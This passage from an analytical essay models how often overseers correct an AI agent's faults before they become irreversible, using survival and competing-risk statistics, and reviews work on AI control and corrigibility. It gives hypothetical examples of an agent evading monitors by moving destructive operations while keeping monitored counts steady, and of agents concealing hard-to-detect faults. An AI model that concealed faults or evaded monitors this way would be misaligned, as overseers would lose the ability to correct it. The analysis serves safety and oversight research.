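| 90 percent on day 1, 10 percent on day 291 | 0.87 |

The overseers in the last row leave one fault in ten undetected for most of a year, but they still do far better than overseers who find every fault on day 30.

A larger standard deviation does not guarantee a higher W. Suppose overseers find 99 percent of faults on day 20 and the rest on day 1,020. The mean is again 30 days and the standard deviation is about 100 days, compared with 87 in the last row of the table, but W is only 0.51. The extra spread comes from a few extremely late detections, with hardly any faults found sooner to offset them.

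This effect also appears in economics. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) explains that someone who discounts the future in the standard way prefers a reward at a random time to the same reward at the average of that time. Yet in an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues that the paper cites, only 2.9 percent of subjects took the riskier timing in all five choices, while 12.4 percent always took the safer one. Against a constant hazard, a more predictable detection time with the same average never increases the chance of correcting a fault in time and usually reduces it, though a manager may well prefer the predictable schedule.

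Small variations in timing hardly matter, though. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) considers a reward that comes one period early or one period late instead of on time. If early and late are equally likely, its formula implies an advantage of at most half the square of the per-period hazard. For a hazard of one in thirty a day, that is less than 0.06 percentage points. The jump to 0.87 comes from finding most faults almost immediately.

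Variation in N has the opposite effect. If detection has a constant hazard λ, a fault is still undetected at time t with probability exp(−λt), so

W = 1 − E[exp(−λN)],

and spreading N out around the same mean cannot raise W. With both averages at 30 days, a fixed N gives 0.63 and a constant hazard gives 0.50. If 90 percent of faults become irreversible on day 1 and the rest on day 291, W is 0.13. That is just below the break-even value of 0.136 in the earlier cost example, so the right would cost slightly more than it returned. Even overseers who found every fault on day 2, fifteen times faster than the average N, would correct only one in ten in time.

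### Early, constant and late danger

The Weibull distribution, a standard model for lifetimes, covers a range of patterns between these extremes. Under it, a fault is still reversible at time t with probability

S_N(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s stretches or compresses time, and the shape k determines whether the hazard, (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1), falls over time (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1). The mean is s·Γ(1 + 1/k), where Γ is the gamma function. For a mean of 30 days, the scales for shapes of 0.5, 1 and 3 are 15, 30 and 33.6 days, respectively.

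The next table gives W for these three versions of N if overseers detect every fault on the same day:

| Day of detection | Early danger (k = 0.5) | Constant danger (k = 1) | Late danger (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 60 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

Early danger might arise when an agent posts a confidential file on a public page. Somebody may copy the file within minutes, but a file nobody has opened after a week may sit unread for months. With k = 0.5, 23 percent of faults become irreversible on the first day and half within about seven days. The mean reaches 30 days only because 8 percent stay reversible for more than 100 days. A falling hazard can also come from mixing fast and slow kinds of fault, but W is the same either way if the distribution of N is the same.

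Constant danger is a reasonable model for a fault that an outside event could make permanent on any day, such as a customer acting on an agent's wrong advice. Late danger is a better model when losses build up slowly or depend on something running out. For example, staff may be able to take over an agent's work for the first few weeks but then gradually forget the procedure.

Bringing detection forward from day 30 to day 10 adds 0.20 to W under early danger and 0.48 under late danger. Moving it from day 10 to day 1 adds another 0.33 under early danger but only 0.03 under late danger. An operator facing late danger therefore has little reason to speed up detection much beyond day 10, whereas one facing early danger gains most from getting it down to day 1. When detection happens at day 60, W is instead higher under early danger, because a few faults remain correctable for a long time, whereas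 under late danger almost none do.

Jensen's result also depends on the shape of N. Suppose detection has a constant hazard and averages 10 days instead of always happening on day 10. W then becomes 0.52 for early danger, 0.75 for constant danger and 0.91 for late danger. The extra variation raises W in the first two cases but lowers it from 0.97 in the third. Under late danger, nearly every fault is still reversible in the first ten days, so finding some of them sooner gains almost nothing, while the faults that overseers find after a month are often irreversible.

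### Fixed deadlines

In the extreme form of late danger, every fault becomes irreversible at the same age T, as with the wholesaler's fourteen-day backups. W is then the share of faults corrected before T. If the response delay is r, W is the share detected before T − r.

The average detection time is a very poor guide to W in this case. Overseers who find every fault on day 15 average 15 days and have a W of 0, while overseers who find 60 percent of faults on day 13 and the rest on day 200 average about 88 days and have a W of 0.6. Detecting a fault on day 13 instead of day 15 prevents all of the main loss, and detecting it even earlier, on day 3, prevents no more of that loss.

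Some physical or financial limits behave almost like deadlines. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph, models an agent whose level of risk drifts towards a limit after something has gone wrong. In its worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, a trading agent starts 2 units below its leverage limit and drifts towards it at 0.1 units per second, so it breaches the limit after about 20 seconds. Monitors that take a reading every tenth of a second detect the drift after 3.5 seconds on average, and the intervention takes another 0.05 seconds. If they took a reading only every 30 seconds, the same formula would give an average detection time of about 17 minutes, long after the breach.

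Nagaraj and Lee require the average detection time plus the reaction time to be shorter than the time to the limit, "with margin". The margin matters because the condition compares averages. If detection usually takes 3 seconds but occasionally takes 60, the average can easily meet the condition while the slow cases still breach the limit. Large random fluctuations in the agent's risk level would also spread out N, making the deadline less definite.

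### Long tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if very long times are much more common than under a constant hazard. Heavy tails can make the average useless. Suppose the probability that a fault is still undetected after t days is 1/(1 + t). Overseers find half of all faults within one day, 91 percent within ten days and 99 percent within 99 days. The average detection time is still infinite, because the rare slow cases take so long. An operator would see the recorded average keep rising as the records got longer.

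Yet W is 0.90 if N has a constant hazard and a mean of 30 days, and 0.93 if N is fixed at 14 days. The average detection time is infinite because of faults that the overseers would have found too late anyway, and finding them after one year instead of fifty would not change W.

This is a reason to judge overseers by the share of faults they correct in time, but only if the main loss is a fixed amount. If an undetected fault keeps doing damage every day, the tail matters a great deal. With the distribution above and damage that never stops, the expected loss is infinite even though W is 0.90.

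Heavy tails in N are dangerous for the opposite reason, because a few faults that stay reversible for a very long time can make the average N misleadingly high. If the probability that a fault is still reversible after t days is 1/(1 + t), the average N is infinite. But W is only 0.10 when overseers have a constant detection hazard and an average detection time of 30 days.

### Equal shapes and proportional hazards

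A formula for W exists when both times have Weibull distributions with the same shape k. Let s_D and s_N be the two scales. Multiplying the density of D by the probability that N is longer gives

W = ∫₀^∞ k·t^(k−1)·s_D^(−k) · exp(−t^k·(s_D^(−k) + s_N^(−k))) dt.

Substituting x = t^k turns this into the integral of a simple exponential, and the result is

W = s_D^(−k) / (s_D^(−k) + s_N^(−k)) = 1/(1 + (s_D/s_N)^k).

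Because the shapes are equal, the ratio of scales is also the ratio of average times. If detection is twice as fast as irreversibility, W is 0.59 for k = 0.5, 0.67 for k = 1 and 0.89 for k = 3. If detection is half as fast, the values are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.11. The higher k is, the less both times vary, and the more often the one that is faster on average comes first. For W to reach 0.9, detection needs to be 81 times as fast as irreversibility when k is 0.5, nine times as fast when k is 1, and about 2.1 times as fast when k is 3.

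Reliability engineers have long calculated the same kind of probability under the name "stress–strength reliability", the chance that a component's strength exceeds the stress on it. Here N is the strength and C is the stress. *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) notes that for two exponential variables, which have constant hazards, the probability reduces to a ratio of rates, which is the earlier formula λ/(λ + μ). For an extended version of the Weibull family, *A Novel Three-Parameter Extended Weibull Distribution for Health Data Modelling* (2026) obtains a closed formula when the shape parameters match and uses numerical integration when they don't. The values of 0.52 and 0.91 for a constant detection hazard against early and late danger also come from unequal shapes.

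Equal-shape Weibull times are a special case of proportional hazards, in which the two hazards rise and fall together and keep a constant ratio. Write them as λ₀·g(t) and μ₀·g(t), where g(t) is any common time pattern, and let G(t) be the total of g up to time t. Then

W = ∫₀^∞ λ₀·g(t)·exp(−(λ₀ + μ₀)·G(t)) dt = λ₀/(λ₀ + μ₀).

If the hazards of detection and permanent damage rise and fall in proportion, their shared pattern over time does not affect W, because the chance that the first event is detection is the same whenever it happens. For example, W does not change if both hazards drop to zero while the agent is idle at weekends, or if both grow in proportion as its workload increases each week. The formula does require that one of the two events eventually happens. If the operator retires the agent early, some faults will end without either detection or permanent damage.

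Medical statisticians use an equivalent result. In a clinical trial, the win ratio is calculated from pairs of patients, one from each arm. It is the number of pairs in which the treated patient does better divided by the number in which the treated patient does worse. *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* explains that under proportional hazards the win ratio is one divided by the hazard ratio, and the proportion of wins is (win ratio)/(1 + win ratio). If the hazard of irreversibility is a third of the hazard of detection, the win ratio is 3 and W is 3/4, as before. This conversion holds only if the model that produced the hazard ratio has no other explanatory variables. An analyst who has adjusted for deployment type, for example, cannot convert the adjusted ratio directly into an overall W.

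Proportionality is a strong assumption, and timing matters a lot when it fails. Suppose users are quick to notice that an agent has started behaving oddly but get used to it after ten days, so the detection hazard is 0.20 per day for the first ten days after onset and 0.02 afterwards. If the hazard of irreversibility is 0.02 for those ten days and 0.20 afterwards, W is 0.82. If the two hazards are swapped, so that the danger is highest in the first ten days, when detection is slow, W is 0.18.

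### Two ceilings that speed cannot raise

The undetectable fraction u keeps W at or below 1 − u, however fast detection is. Faults that are irreversible at once impose a second ceiling. If they make up a fraction a of all faults, and are no easier or harder to detect than the rest,

W = (1 − u)(1 − a)·W₀,

where W₀ is the timely-correction probability among the remaining faults. Since W₀ cannot exceed 1, W cannot exceed (1 − u)(1 − a). With u = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.72.

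Suppose detection and irreversibility have constant hazards, with average times of 10 and 30 days respectively, so that W₀ is 0.75. W is then 0.54. Halving the average detection time raises W to 0.62, and even instant detection would raise it only to 0.72. Halving u instead raises W nearly as much, to 0.61, and may take far fewer resources. The 0.72 ceiling rises to as much as 0.80 if the same faults tend to be both undetectable and immediately irreversible, and falls to 0.70 if no fault is both.

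The undetectable fraction depends on what the monitors can observe. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but never record their targets. The agent can keep the count constant while shifting the operations from a scratch copy of the code to the main version. If this changes nothing else the monitors observe, adding more monitors or taking more frequent or less noisy readings won't reveal the shift, but a single monitor that records the targets would.

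A lack of independent evidence, by contrast, slows detection without making it impossible. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five monitors leaves 84 percent of a single monitor's error variance, and adding more cannot bring it below 80 percent. Five monitors that read the same log therefore detect little more than one does, and a forged log would make all five wrong.

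The immediate fraction a depends partly on the fastest possible response. If every correction takes at least an hour to take effect, a fault that becomes irreversible within twenty minutes can't be corrected in time, just like one that is irreversible at once. Delaying the point at which damage becomes permanent can therefore lower a even if the response gets no faster.

### Can review replace prevention?

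Nagaraj and Lee make the much stronger claim that, for irreversible harm, review and reversibility cannot replace prevention, whatever the budget. Their theorem covers three controls: review that detects and blocks harmful actions, measures that make harm reversible, and prevention, meaning the fraction of catastrophic actions that the system's design makes impossible. They divide the harm in an episode (one bounded interaction of the agent with its environment) into a recoverable part and a catastrophic part.

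The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Total harm is a sum of separate contributions, each of which the controls reduce by a known factor.
2. Review and reversibility reduce the recoverable part exponentially, so enough of either brings it close to zero.
3. Only prevention reduces the catastrophic part, and each catastrophe costs at least some amount θ.
4. The operator judges risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of episodes, and considers a finite set of possible attack scenarios.

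Let p* be the highest probability of a catastrophe in any scenario, and let the shortfall cover the worst fraction 1 − τ of episodes. Even with unlimited review and reversibility, the catastrophic part remains, and the expected shortfall is at least

θ · min{1, p*/(1 − τ)}.

If this lower bound on the shortfall exceeds the operator's tolerance, no combination of the first two controls is acceptable. In the illustrative example, the minimum cost of a catastrophe (θ) is $50,000, the probability of a catastrophe (p*) is about 0.0059, and the shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1 percent of episodes. Catastrophes make up about 59 percent of those episodes, so the lower bound is about $29,700, against a tolerance of $2,500. The simulated shortfall is about $148,000 because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. The cheapest acceptable design makes about 99 percent of catastrophic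 actions impossible.

The third assumption sets a to 1 for catastrophic actions, so the ceiling on W for that class is 0 and faster detection can't help. This impossibility comes from the assumption, but the theorem adds a test that an operator can apply before deployment to check whether the resulting loss is tolerable.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review can block a catastrophic action with probability q, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q and review can partly replace prevention. They describe their result as a claim about how a particular system's controls are arranged, "not a universal law". In their example, q would have to be about 0.92 to bring the lower bound within the tolerance. It would have to be at least 0.98 to bring the simulated shortfall within the tolerance, because all the catastrophes already fall in the worst 1 percent and the shortfall shrinks in proportion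 to their number. Review could therefore replace prevention in principle, but it would have to be almost as thorough.

A later version of the argument adds time by assuming that catastrophic commitments, such as an executed trade or an issued payment, arrive at a constant hazard Λ. The probability of at least one occurring over a period T is then 1 − exp(−ΛT), regardless of the number of monitors, the alarm threshold or the authority to intervene. This result assumes what Nagaraj and Lee call "commit exogeneity", meaning that the commitment takes no time and no intervention while the agent is running changes the hazard.

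The second condition is the weaker one. An attacker might hijack an agent several days before it makes an irreversible payment. If the fault begins with the hijacking, N is the time from then until the payment, and overseers who notice the hijacking can stop the agent first. With the same averages as before, 10 days for detection and 30 for the payment, they stop 75 percent of hijacked agents in time. The model already includes a hidden state of misbehaviour and monitors that can detect it, but under the assumption, stopping the agent does not lower the hazard. The stated defence is that a controller learns of the commitment only when it happens. This is convincing for a payment that comes without warning, but it does not cover a stop prompted by something the agent did the day before.

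The first condition also fails if the commitment takes time. Nagaraj and Lee agree that control then becomes partly possible, but they count a settlement delay, confirmation step or staged commitment as prevention because it changes which actions the agent can take. In the race between C and N, such a delay creates a deadline. Suppose the bank holds every payment for a fixed period and overseers find bad payments at a constant hazard, after 10 days on average. A two-day hold lets them stop 18 percent of bad payments, a 14-day hold 75 percent and a 23-day hold 90 percent. Stopping any of them requires both the hold and the review. Whether prevention can be replaced therefore depends partly on what counts as prevention.

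The claim is right for faults that are immediately irreversible and give no warning. If those are a tenth of all faults, the claim doesn't affect the value of detection for the other nine tenths, and Nagaraj and Lee treat monitoring as decisive for reversible harm. Even a small fraction of irreversible faults can be intolerable at scale, though. In another of their simulations, a catastrophic action gets through review with a probability of about 0.00066 per episode. At a million episodes a year, that is roughly 660 irreversible events.

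### Sorting the shapes

The right is worthless, in the sense used here, if W is below the break-even value, and decisive if W is close to 1. Between these values, it matters how much faster detection raises W. For equal-shape Weibull times, a small percentage cut in detection time raises W by about k·W(1 − W) times that percentage. The gain is largest when W is near 0.5 and k is large, which means the times vary little. Starting from a W of 0.5, a 10 percent cut raises it to 0.51 for k = 0.5, 0.53 for k = 1 and 0.58 for k = 3.

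| Effect of the right | Shapes of the two times | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | Fixed deadline, late detection | The share corrected before the deadline is below break-even |
| Worthless | Early danger or heavy-tailed N | Most faults become irreversible before the overseers can correct them, however long the average N |
| Worthless | Any shape, low ceiling | (1 − u)(1 − a) is below break-even |
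| Decisive | Fixed deadline, early detection | Overseers correct nearly every fault before the deadline |
| Decisive | Late danger, faster detection | u and a are near 0, and overseers correct nearly every fault before the hazard of irreversibility rises |
| Decisive | Heavy-tailed detection with a fast start | u and a are near 0, and overseers correct nearly every fault while few have become irreversible, even if the rest take years |
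| Sensitive to faster detection | Proportional hazards | λ₀ and μ₀ are similar, and u and a are small |
| Sensitive to faster detection | Late danger, similar scales | k is well above 1 for both times, and s_D is close to s_N |
| Sensitive to faster detection | Fixed deadline, detection around the deadline | Many corrections now arrive shortly after the deadline |

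## When detection and irreversibility have a common cause

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that C and N are independent. Without that assumption, the separate distributions of the two times don't determine W. Suppose D is 1 or 100 days and N is 10 or 1,000 days, each with probability one half, and correction takes effect on detection, so C equals D. Correction comes too late only when D is 100 and N is 10, so W is one minus the probability of that combination.

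| How the two times go together | Probability of D = 100 with N = 10 | W |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection always comes with late no return | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Late detection always comes with early no return | 1/2 | 0.5 |

An analyst who measured D in one set of records and N in another would find the same two distributions in all three cases. In this example W equals (3 + ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation between D and N, so only ρ is missing. With more realistic distributions, one number is usually not enough to determine W.

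### A hidden trait behind both times

A more capable agent may make mistakes that look more like good work, which slows detection, and may also get more done per day, which makes those mistakes irreversible sooner. Statisticians call a hidden trait of this kind a frailty, because in medicine it makes some patients more likely than others to fall ill. In a frailty model, the time to detection and the time to irreversibility are independent among faults with the same value of the trait, and are dependent overall only because the trait varies between faults.

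Let z be the trait, and let the detection hazard be 0.1/z per day and the hazard of irreversibility z/30 per day. At z = 1 these are the hazards from the earlier example, with average times of 10 and 30 days. For a given z,

W(z) = (0.1/z) / (0.1/z + z/30) = 3/(3 + z²).

Suppose half of all faults are easy, with z = 1/3, and half are hard, with z = 3. Overseers correct 96 percent of the easy faults in time but only 25 percent of the hard ones, so W is 0.61 overall. If D and N were independent but each kept the same distribution, W would be 0.68. If a trait instead sped up or slowed down both events together, W would be 0.75, because the ratio of the two hazards would be the same for every fault.

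The mixture also changes over time. Easy faults leave the pool sooner, mostly because overseers find them, and by day 10 about 86 percent of the faults still open are hard. Among open faults, the average detection hazard falls from 0.17 per day at onset to 0.07, while the average hazard of irreversibility rises from 0.06 to 0.09. Each fault's own hazards stay constant, and the averages move only because the mixture changes. A manager who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that overseers lose interest after a week and that faults become more dangerous with age.

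### Varying the dependence alone

Frailty models explain where dependence comes from, but changing the trait usually changes the separate distributions too. A copula lets an analyst change only the dependence. The idea is to replace each time by its percentile. If F_D and F_N are the distribution functions of the two times, then U = F_D(D) and V = F_N(N) are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the times are continuous. A copula K is the joint distribution of these two percentiles, and it gives

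P(D ≤ t, N ≤ s) = K(F_D(t), F_N(s)).

Independence corresponds to K(u, v) = uv. Any other copula leaves the separate distributions as they were but pairs their values differently. For constant hazards with averages of 10 and 30 days, different copulas give these results:

| Dependence | W |
|---|---|
| Same percentile for both times | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.75 |
| Opposite percentiles | 0.68 |
| Worst possible pairing | 0.38 |

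If the percentiles are the same, N is always three times D, so the overseers always win. W is lowest when as many faults as possible are detected just after the point of no return. Opposite percentiles don't minimize W, because they pair the latest detections with the earliest points of no return, when later ones would still have come before detection. By day 16.5, overseers have detected 81 percent of faults and 42 percent have passed the point of no return. However the times are paired, at least 81 − 42 = 39 percent of faults (38.5 before rounding) must have been detected by that day and become irreversible only later, so W can't be lower than that.

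Near misses on this scale would be a strange coincidence in a passive system, but less so if an agent watches for signs of an investigation and completes an irreversible step when it sees them. Overseers also respond to the system, since good ones look hardest at systems that seem about to fail. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, remark that only a poor engineer would schedule preventive maintenance independently of a component's lifetime. In both cases, one side's timing responds to the other's, so independence is a bad starting assumption.

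### What first events leave open

Fault records often contain only the first event and its time, so they lack N for any fault corrected in time. *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues* explains that such data determine the cumulative incidence of each event and therefore the hazard of each event among cases still open. The question is whether an analyst can recover the separate distributions of D and N from these quantities.

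Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that first-event data cannot show whether D and N are independent without further assumptions. For any joint distribution of D and N, dividing the rate of first detections at each time t by the share of faults still open gives a hazard for detection, and the same calculation gives one for irreversibility. Two independent times with these hazards have the same first-event probabilities at every t as the original pair. An independent model can therefore always fit, even when the analyst knows those probabilities perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence of independence.

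The example in the proof uses a family of joint distributions with

P(D > t, N > s) = exp(−λt − μs − θts).

Setting s to 0 leaves exp(−λt), and setting t to 0 leaves exp(−μs), so detection time and no-return time each have a constant hazard whatever the value of θ. When θ is positive, faults that are detected late tend to pass the point of no return early. With λ = 0.1, μ = 1/30 and θ = 1/300, the largest valid value for these rates, W is 0.70 instead of 0.75. An analyst with perfect first-event records who assumed independence would calculate that 8 percent of faults are still reversible after 30 days, when the true figure is 37 percent.

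The same analyst would still get W right. If every fault eventually ends in one event or the other and somebody records which, W is the share that ended in correction. An operator can therefore find out how well the right has worked so far, but Tsiatis's result means they can't predict from those records alone how well it would work after a change.

Suppose three quarters of faults end in detection and one quarter in irreversibility, at a constant total rate, and the operator wants to add an approval step that delays every correction by five days. If the times to detection and irreversibility are independent, W falls from 0.75 to 0.63. But the records fit equally well if every detected fault was less than five days from becoming irreversible, in which case W falls to 0, or if all of them were months away, in which case W stays at 0.75. The benefit of faster detection is also uncertain, because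 nobody knows how much earlier the overseers would have needed to detect the other quarter.

In 1976 Peterson worked out how far the separate distributions can vary. In the notation used here, the bounds for detection are

P(D ≤ t and D < N) ≤ P(D ≤ t) ≤ P(D ≤ t and D < N) + P(N ≤ t and N < D).

The lower bound assumes that overseers would have found none of the irreversible faults by time t, and the upper bound assumes that they would have found all of them almost immediately after they became irreversible. In the table of 100 faults, the four-day cumulative incidences were 51 percent for detection and 25 percent for irreversibility. The chance of detection within four days, if faults never became irreversible, is therefore between 51 and 76 percent. The earlier figure of 59 percent holds if the times to detection and irreversibility are independent.

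The range can be wide. In Bedford and Meilijson's example of ten machines, five were seen to fail, at times 2, 4.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.8, and observation of the other five ended at 1, 1.5, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.1. By time 5, three machines had failed and four were no longer being observed, so between 30 and 70 percent would have failed by then. The standard estimate, which assumes independence, is 47.5 percent.

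Only some of the curves between Peterson's bounds are possible. Bedford and Meilijson credit Crowder with observing that the gap between the true distribution and the lower bound can never shrink over time, because it consists of unobserved events, which can only accumulate. Many different curves still meet this condition.

Bedford and Meilijson also warn that independence can be the most optimistic assumption. In the approval example, the total rate is a constant 0.133 per day, and a quarter of first events are irreversibility. By their argument, if N has a constant hazard, that hazard is at least 1/30 per day and less than 0.133. The average N is then between 7.5 and 30 days, and independence gives the longest. More generally, assuming independence overestimates N if overseers tend to find the faults that were about to become irreversible, and underestimates it if they tend to find the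 slow ones, as in the example with θ.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most direct remedy is to observe both times for the same fault. For a corrected fault, an operator can often calculate N from a fixed rule, such as the expiry date of a backup. For a fault that has already become irreversible, the operator can keep investigating and record D when someone finds it, as happened by accident with the wholesaler's clerk. Organisations have little incentive to do this, since finding a fault that late no longer saves anything and may embarrass someone. But without these records, they cannot tell a near miss from a fault that would have stayed hidden for years.

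A drill can supply the same information. A team can plant a fault in an isolated copy of the system, leave it uncorrected after the overseers have found it, and see when the damage would have become permanent. This measures the dependence between detection time and time to irreversibility for planted faults, which may be weaker than for real ones if the team only plants faults it knows how to describe.

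Recorded characteristics of each case also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which the negative result no longer holds once such explanatory variables are included, for two standard classes of model. Intuitively, something must change either the time to detection or the time to irreversibility without affecting the other. If some deployments had few reviewers for reasons unrelated to the agent, their faults went undetected for longer, and the operator can observe more of N than usual. The argument fails if managers assigned fewer reviewers to agents they considered safe, because the number of reviewers is then related to N.

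Assuming a particular shape for one distribution can sometimes make it possible to determine that distribution from the data. In another of Bedford and Meilijson's examples, quality control removes every machine that would fail before a certain age, so nobody sees an early failure. An analyst who doesn't know the removal rule but assumes a constant failure hazard can recover that hazard exactly, given enough data, provided the average lifetime is at least the cut-off age. If the average lifetime is shorter, a range of hazards remains possible. The result depends on the assumed shape being correct, and there is little reason to expect the hazard of irreversibility to be constant.

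If none of this is available, an analyst can assume a range of copulas or frailties and report the resulting range of W. A range is less satisfying than one number, but it shows whether the unknown dependence could change a decision.

### What the agent itself contributes

The agent's conduct can create or remove dependence between detection and irreversibility. A non-resistant agent neither obstructs correction nor deceives its overseers. Non-resistance affects what happens after somebody decides to intervene, but the detection time D still depends on the overseers' own methods. Active support includes honest reporting, which adds a second way to detect faults and so raises the detection rate λ. Concealment lowers λ, and an agent that conceals faults does not count as non-resistant even if it stops at once when told to.

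This example uses the easy and hard faults of the frailty model, with instant response as before. An honest agent reports faults at a hazard of 0.2 per day, on top of the overseers' own detection hazard. A concealing agent cuts the detection hazard for hard faults to a tenth of its usual value.

| Conduct of the agent | W, easy faults | W, hard faults | W overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resistant, reports nothing | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
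| Reports easy faults only | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Reports hard faults only | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Reports both | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Stops when told, conceals hard faults | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Nearly all the benefit of reporting comes from reports of hard faults, because the overseers would have found nearly all the easy ones in time anyway. Reporting easy faults would still look like a success, since their average detection time would fall from 3.3 days to 2 and the operator would receive a steady stream of accurate reports.

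The trait that makes a fault hard to detect might also make the agent less likely to report it. The agent may miss a subtle error that its overseers also miss, and an agent with aims of its own has more reason to report a formatting mistake than a hidden copy of its files. An agent's honesty about mistakes people can easily check is therefore weak evidence about whether it will report the ones they can't, which are the reports that matter most.

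### Does repeated correction run out of visible faults?

The same issue underlies a dispute about whether developers can make an AI system safe by fixing one fault after another. Gillen argues against this idea in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Engineers normally improve a design by testing it, understanding what went wrong and fixing it. Gillen expects this process to remove the detectable problems of an advanced AI system quickly, then stall before it reaches the important ones, because the engineers no longer have failures to learn from.

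The essay compares the task to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builder can test it only on a lake. Lake tests can reveal leaks and excessive drag, which the builder can fix, but not rusted bolts giving way under storm waves. To prevent that failure, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For AI, the storm corresponds to the situation after a system has helped with many research projects, learned from them and redesigned parts of itself. Gillen adds that training makes the problem worse than in shipbuilding, because developers can train a system on examples of a bad behaviour until the behaviour disappears without knowing whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test.

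To illustrate the argument, suppose a system has 100 faults, 80 visible and 20 hidden. Each round of testing finds and repairs half of the remaining visible faults, and no new faults appear. The last column shows what happens if the agent also helps expose a fifth of the remaining hidden faults in each round.

| Rounds completed | Visible faults left | Hidden faults left, no help | Hidden faults left, with help |
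|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.1 |

Without help, the developers find 40 faults in the first round and between two and three in the fifth. After the fifth round, the undetectable fraction u has risen from 20 to 89 percent, so the low count doesn't mean the system is nearly free of faults. The repairs were still worth making, since the system has far fewer faults than before, but the developers learn very little from them about the 20 undetectable faults. If one repair in ten only hid the symptom, there would be about 28 hidden faults after five rounds, more than at the start.

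The reply is that the system can help. In Paul Christiano's original version, which Gillen quotes, an agent that roughly shares its overseer's preferences knows that the overseer would want it to share them more closely, so it has a reason to help. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes training an AI for corrigibility alone, with no other goal that could give it a reason to protect itself. An almost-corrigible system should then help its overseers make it more corrigible, and successive corrections should bring it closer to full corrigibility. This is the "basin of attraction" in Gillen's title, and it corresponds to the last column of the table.

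Harms never claimed that this was certain to work. In the proposal, Harms also mentions an opposing pressure, by which almost-corrigible systems learn to become less corrigible, and says it is unclear which pressure would dominate. Harms has since acknowledged a critical flaw in the basin metaphor and become more doubtful that the approach can succeed without better theory. A reviewer of the proposal defends a weaker claim, that the advantage is important but less reliable than the metaphor suggests.

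Gillen's main objection to the reply is that, before the system's circumstances change, it has to guess which of its present habits will fail later, much as the researchers do. Even an honest system can't report a fault it hasn't discovered. If the system gives a weaker form of help, telling the truth when asked but not looking for flaws, the humans have to think of the right question. After the change, the system may know about the fault but no longer want it corrected.

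A commenter on the essay asks why there could not be an intermediate stage, in which the system has started to run into a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen grants that this can happen but expects most such changes of motive to be abrupt, since someone who realises that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. The commenter replies that people often lose a religious faith in stages, with suspicions long before the final break. Gillen partly accepts the analogy and agrees that overseers could sometimes intervene during a gradual change of this kind.

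This exchange is about another race, between the system reporting a fault it has noticed and ceasing to be willing to be corrected. Suppose the system reports the fault at a hazard of 0.2 per day while it is still willing. The probability that it reports the fault is 1 − exp(−2), or 86 percent, if that window lasts ten days, and below 1 percent if it lasts an hour. Neither side has measurements of the window for the kind of system they have in mind.

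The disagreement is therefore about whether a partly corrigible system will report the faults its overseers could not otherwise find, before those faults take away its willingness to report them. Both sides can accept that repeated correction removes visible faults. If the system reports the hidden ones in time, developers can continue by correcting those too. Otherwise, the number of hidden faults stays the same, however many rounds of correction the developers complete. Non-resistance doesn't guarantee that the system will report its faults, since a system can accept every correction without ever pointing out that one is needed.

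Gillen goes further and considers the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail". That estimate rests on imagining many ways a design could pass every test and still go wrong later, a method that Gillen admits is hard to apply without bias. The argument that visible faults run out is much stronger than the estimate. It also allows for a remedy that Gillen names, which is to use architectures legible enough for engineers to read a system's beliefs and desires and verify that they are the real ones. This would give hidden faults a positive detection hazard even if the system never reported anything.

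Developers can already test part of the premise by planting faults that their monitors miss but the agent could discover, then counting how many it reports without being asked. A low count would weaken the reply, because the system would be failing to help under easy conditions. A high count would give the reply some support, but it would not answer Gillen's objection, which concerns faults that emerge only after the system has changed.

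## Estimating the two times from incident and evaluation records

A team that plants a fault knows when the fault began, but an analyst studying a real one has to reconstruct the dates from logs, alerts and emails created for other purposes. Published records from 2025 and 2026 contain enough information to date some detections, but rarely enough to establish whether a correction came in time.

### What to record

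For each fault, an analyst needs six fields:

- onset, with the reason for choosing that date;
- first signal, the earliest alert, complaint or log entry from which an overseer could have recognised the fault;
- recognition, with the name of the overseer who recognised it;
- effective correction, when the change began to protect against the main loss;
- no return, if the fault reached it, with an explanation of why repair stopped being possible;
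- end of observation, the last date on which anybody checked the state of the fault, and why the checking stopped.

The detection time D runs from onset to recognition, the correction time R runs from recognition to correction, and the time to irreversibility N runs from onset to the point of no return. The time of the first signal divides D into the wait for evidence and the wait for someone to understand it. Better monitors shorten the wait for evidence, but if alerts sit unread for a week, the operator needs more reviewers.

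An empty no-return field is ambiguous. If somebody checked on day 20 and the fault was still reversible, N is more than 20 days. If nobody checked, the record contains no information about N. The analyst should record which case applies and give the earliest and latest possible dates wherever the exact date is uncertain.

### Ten faults and two estimators

The Aalen–Johansen estimator turns such records into cumulative incidences. It does the same sum as the daily table of 100 faults, but works with events on any date. For corrections, the formula is

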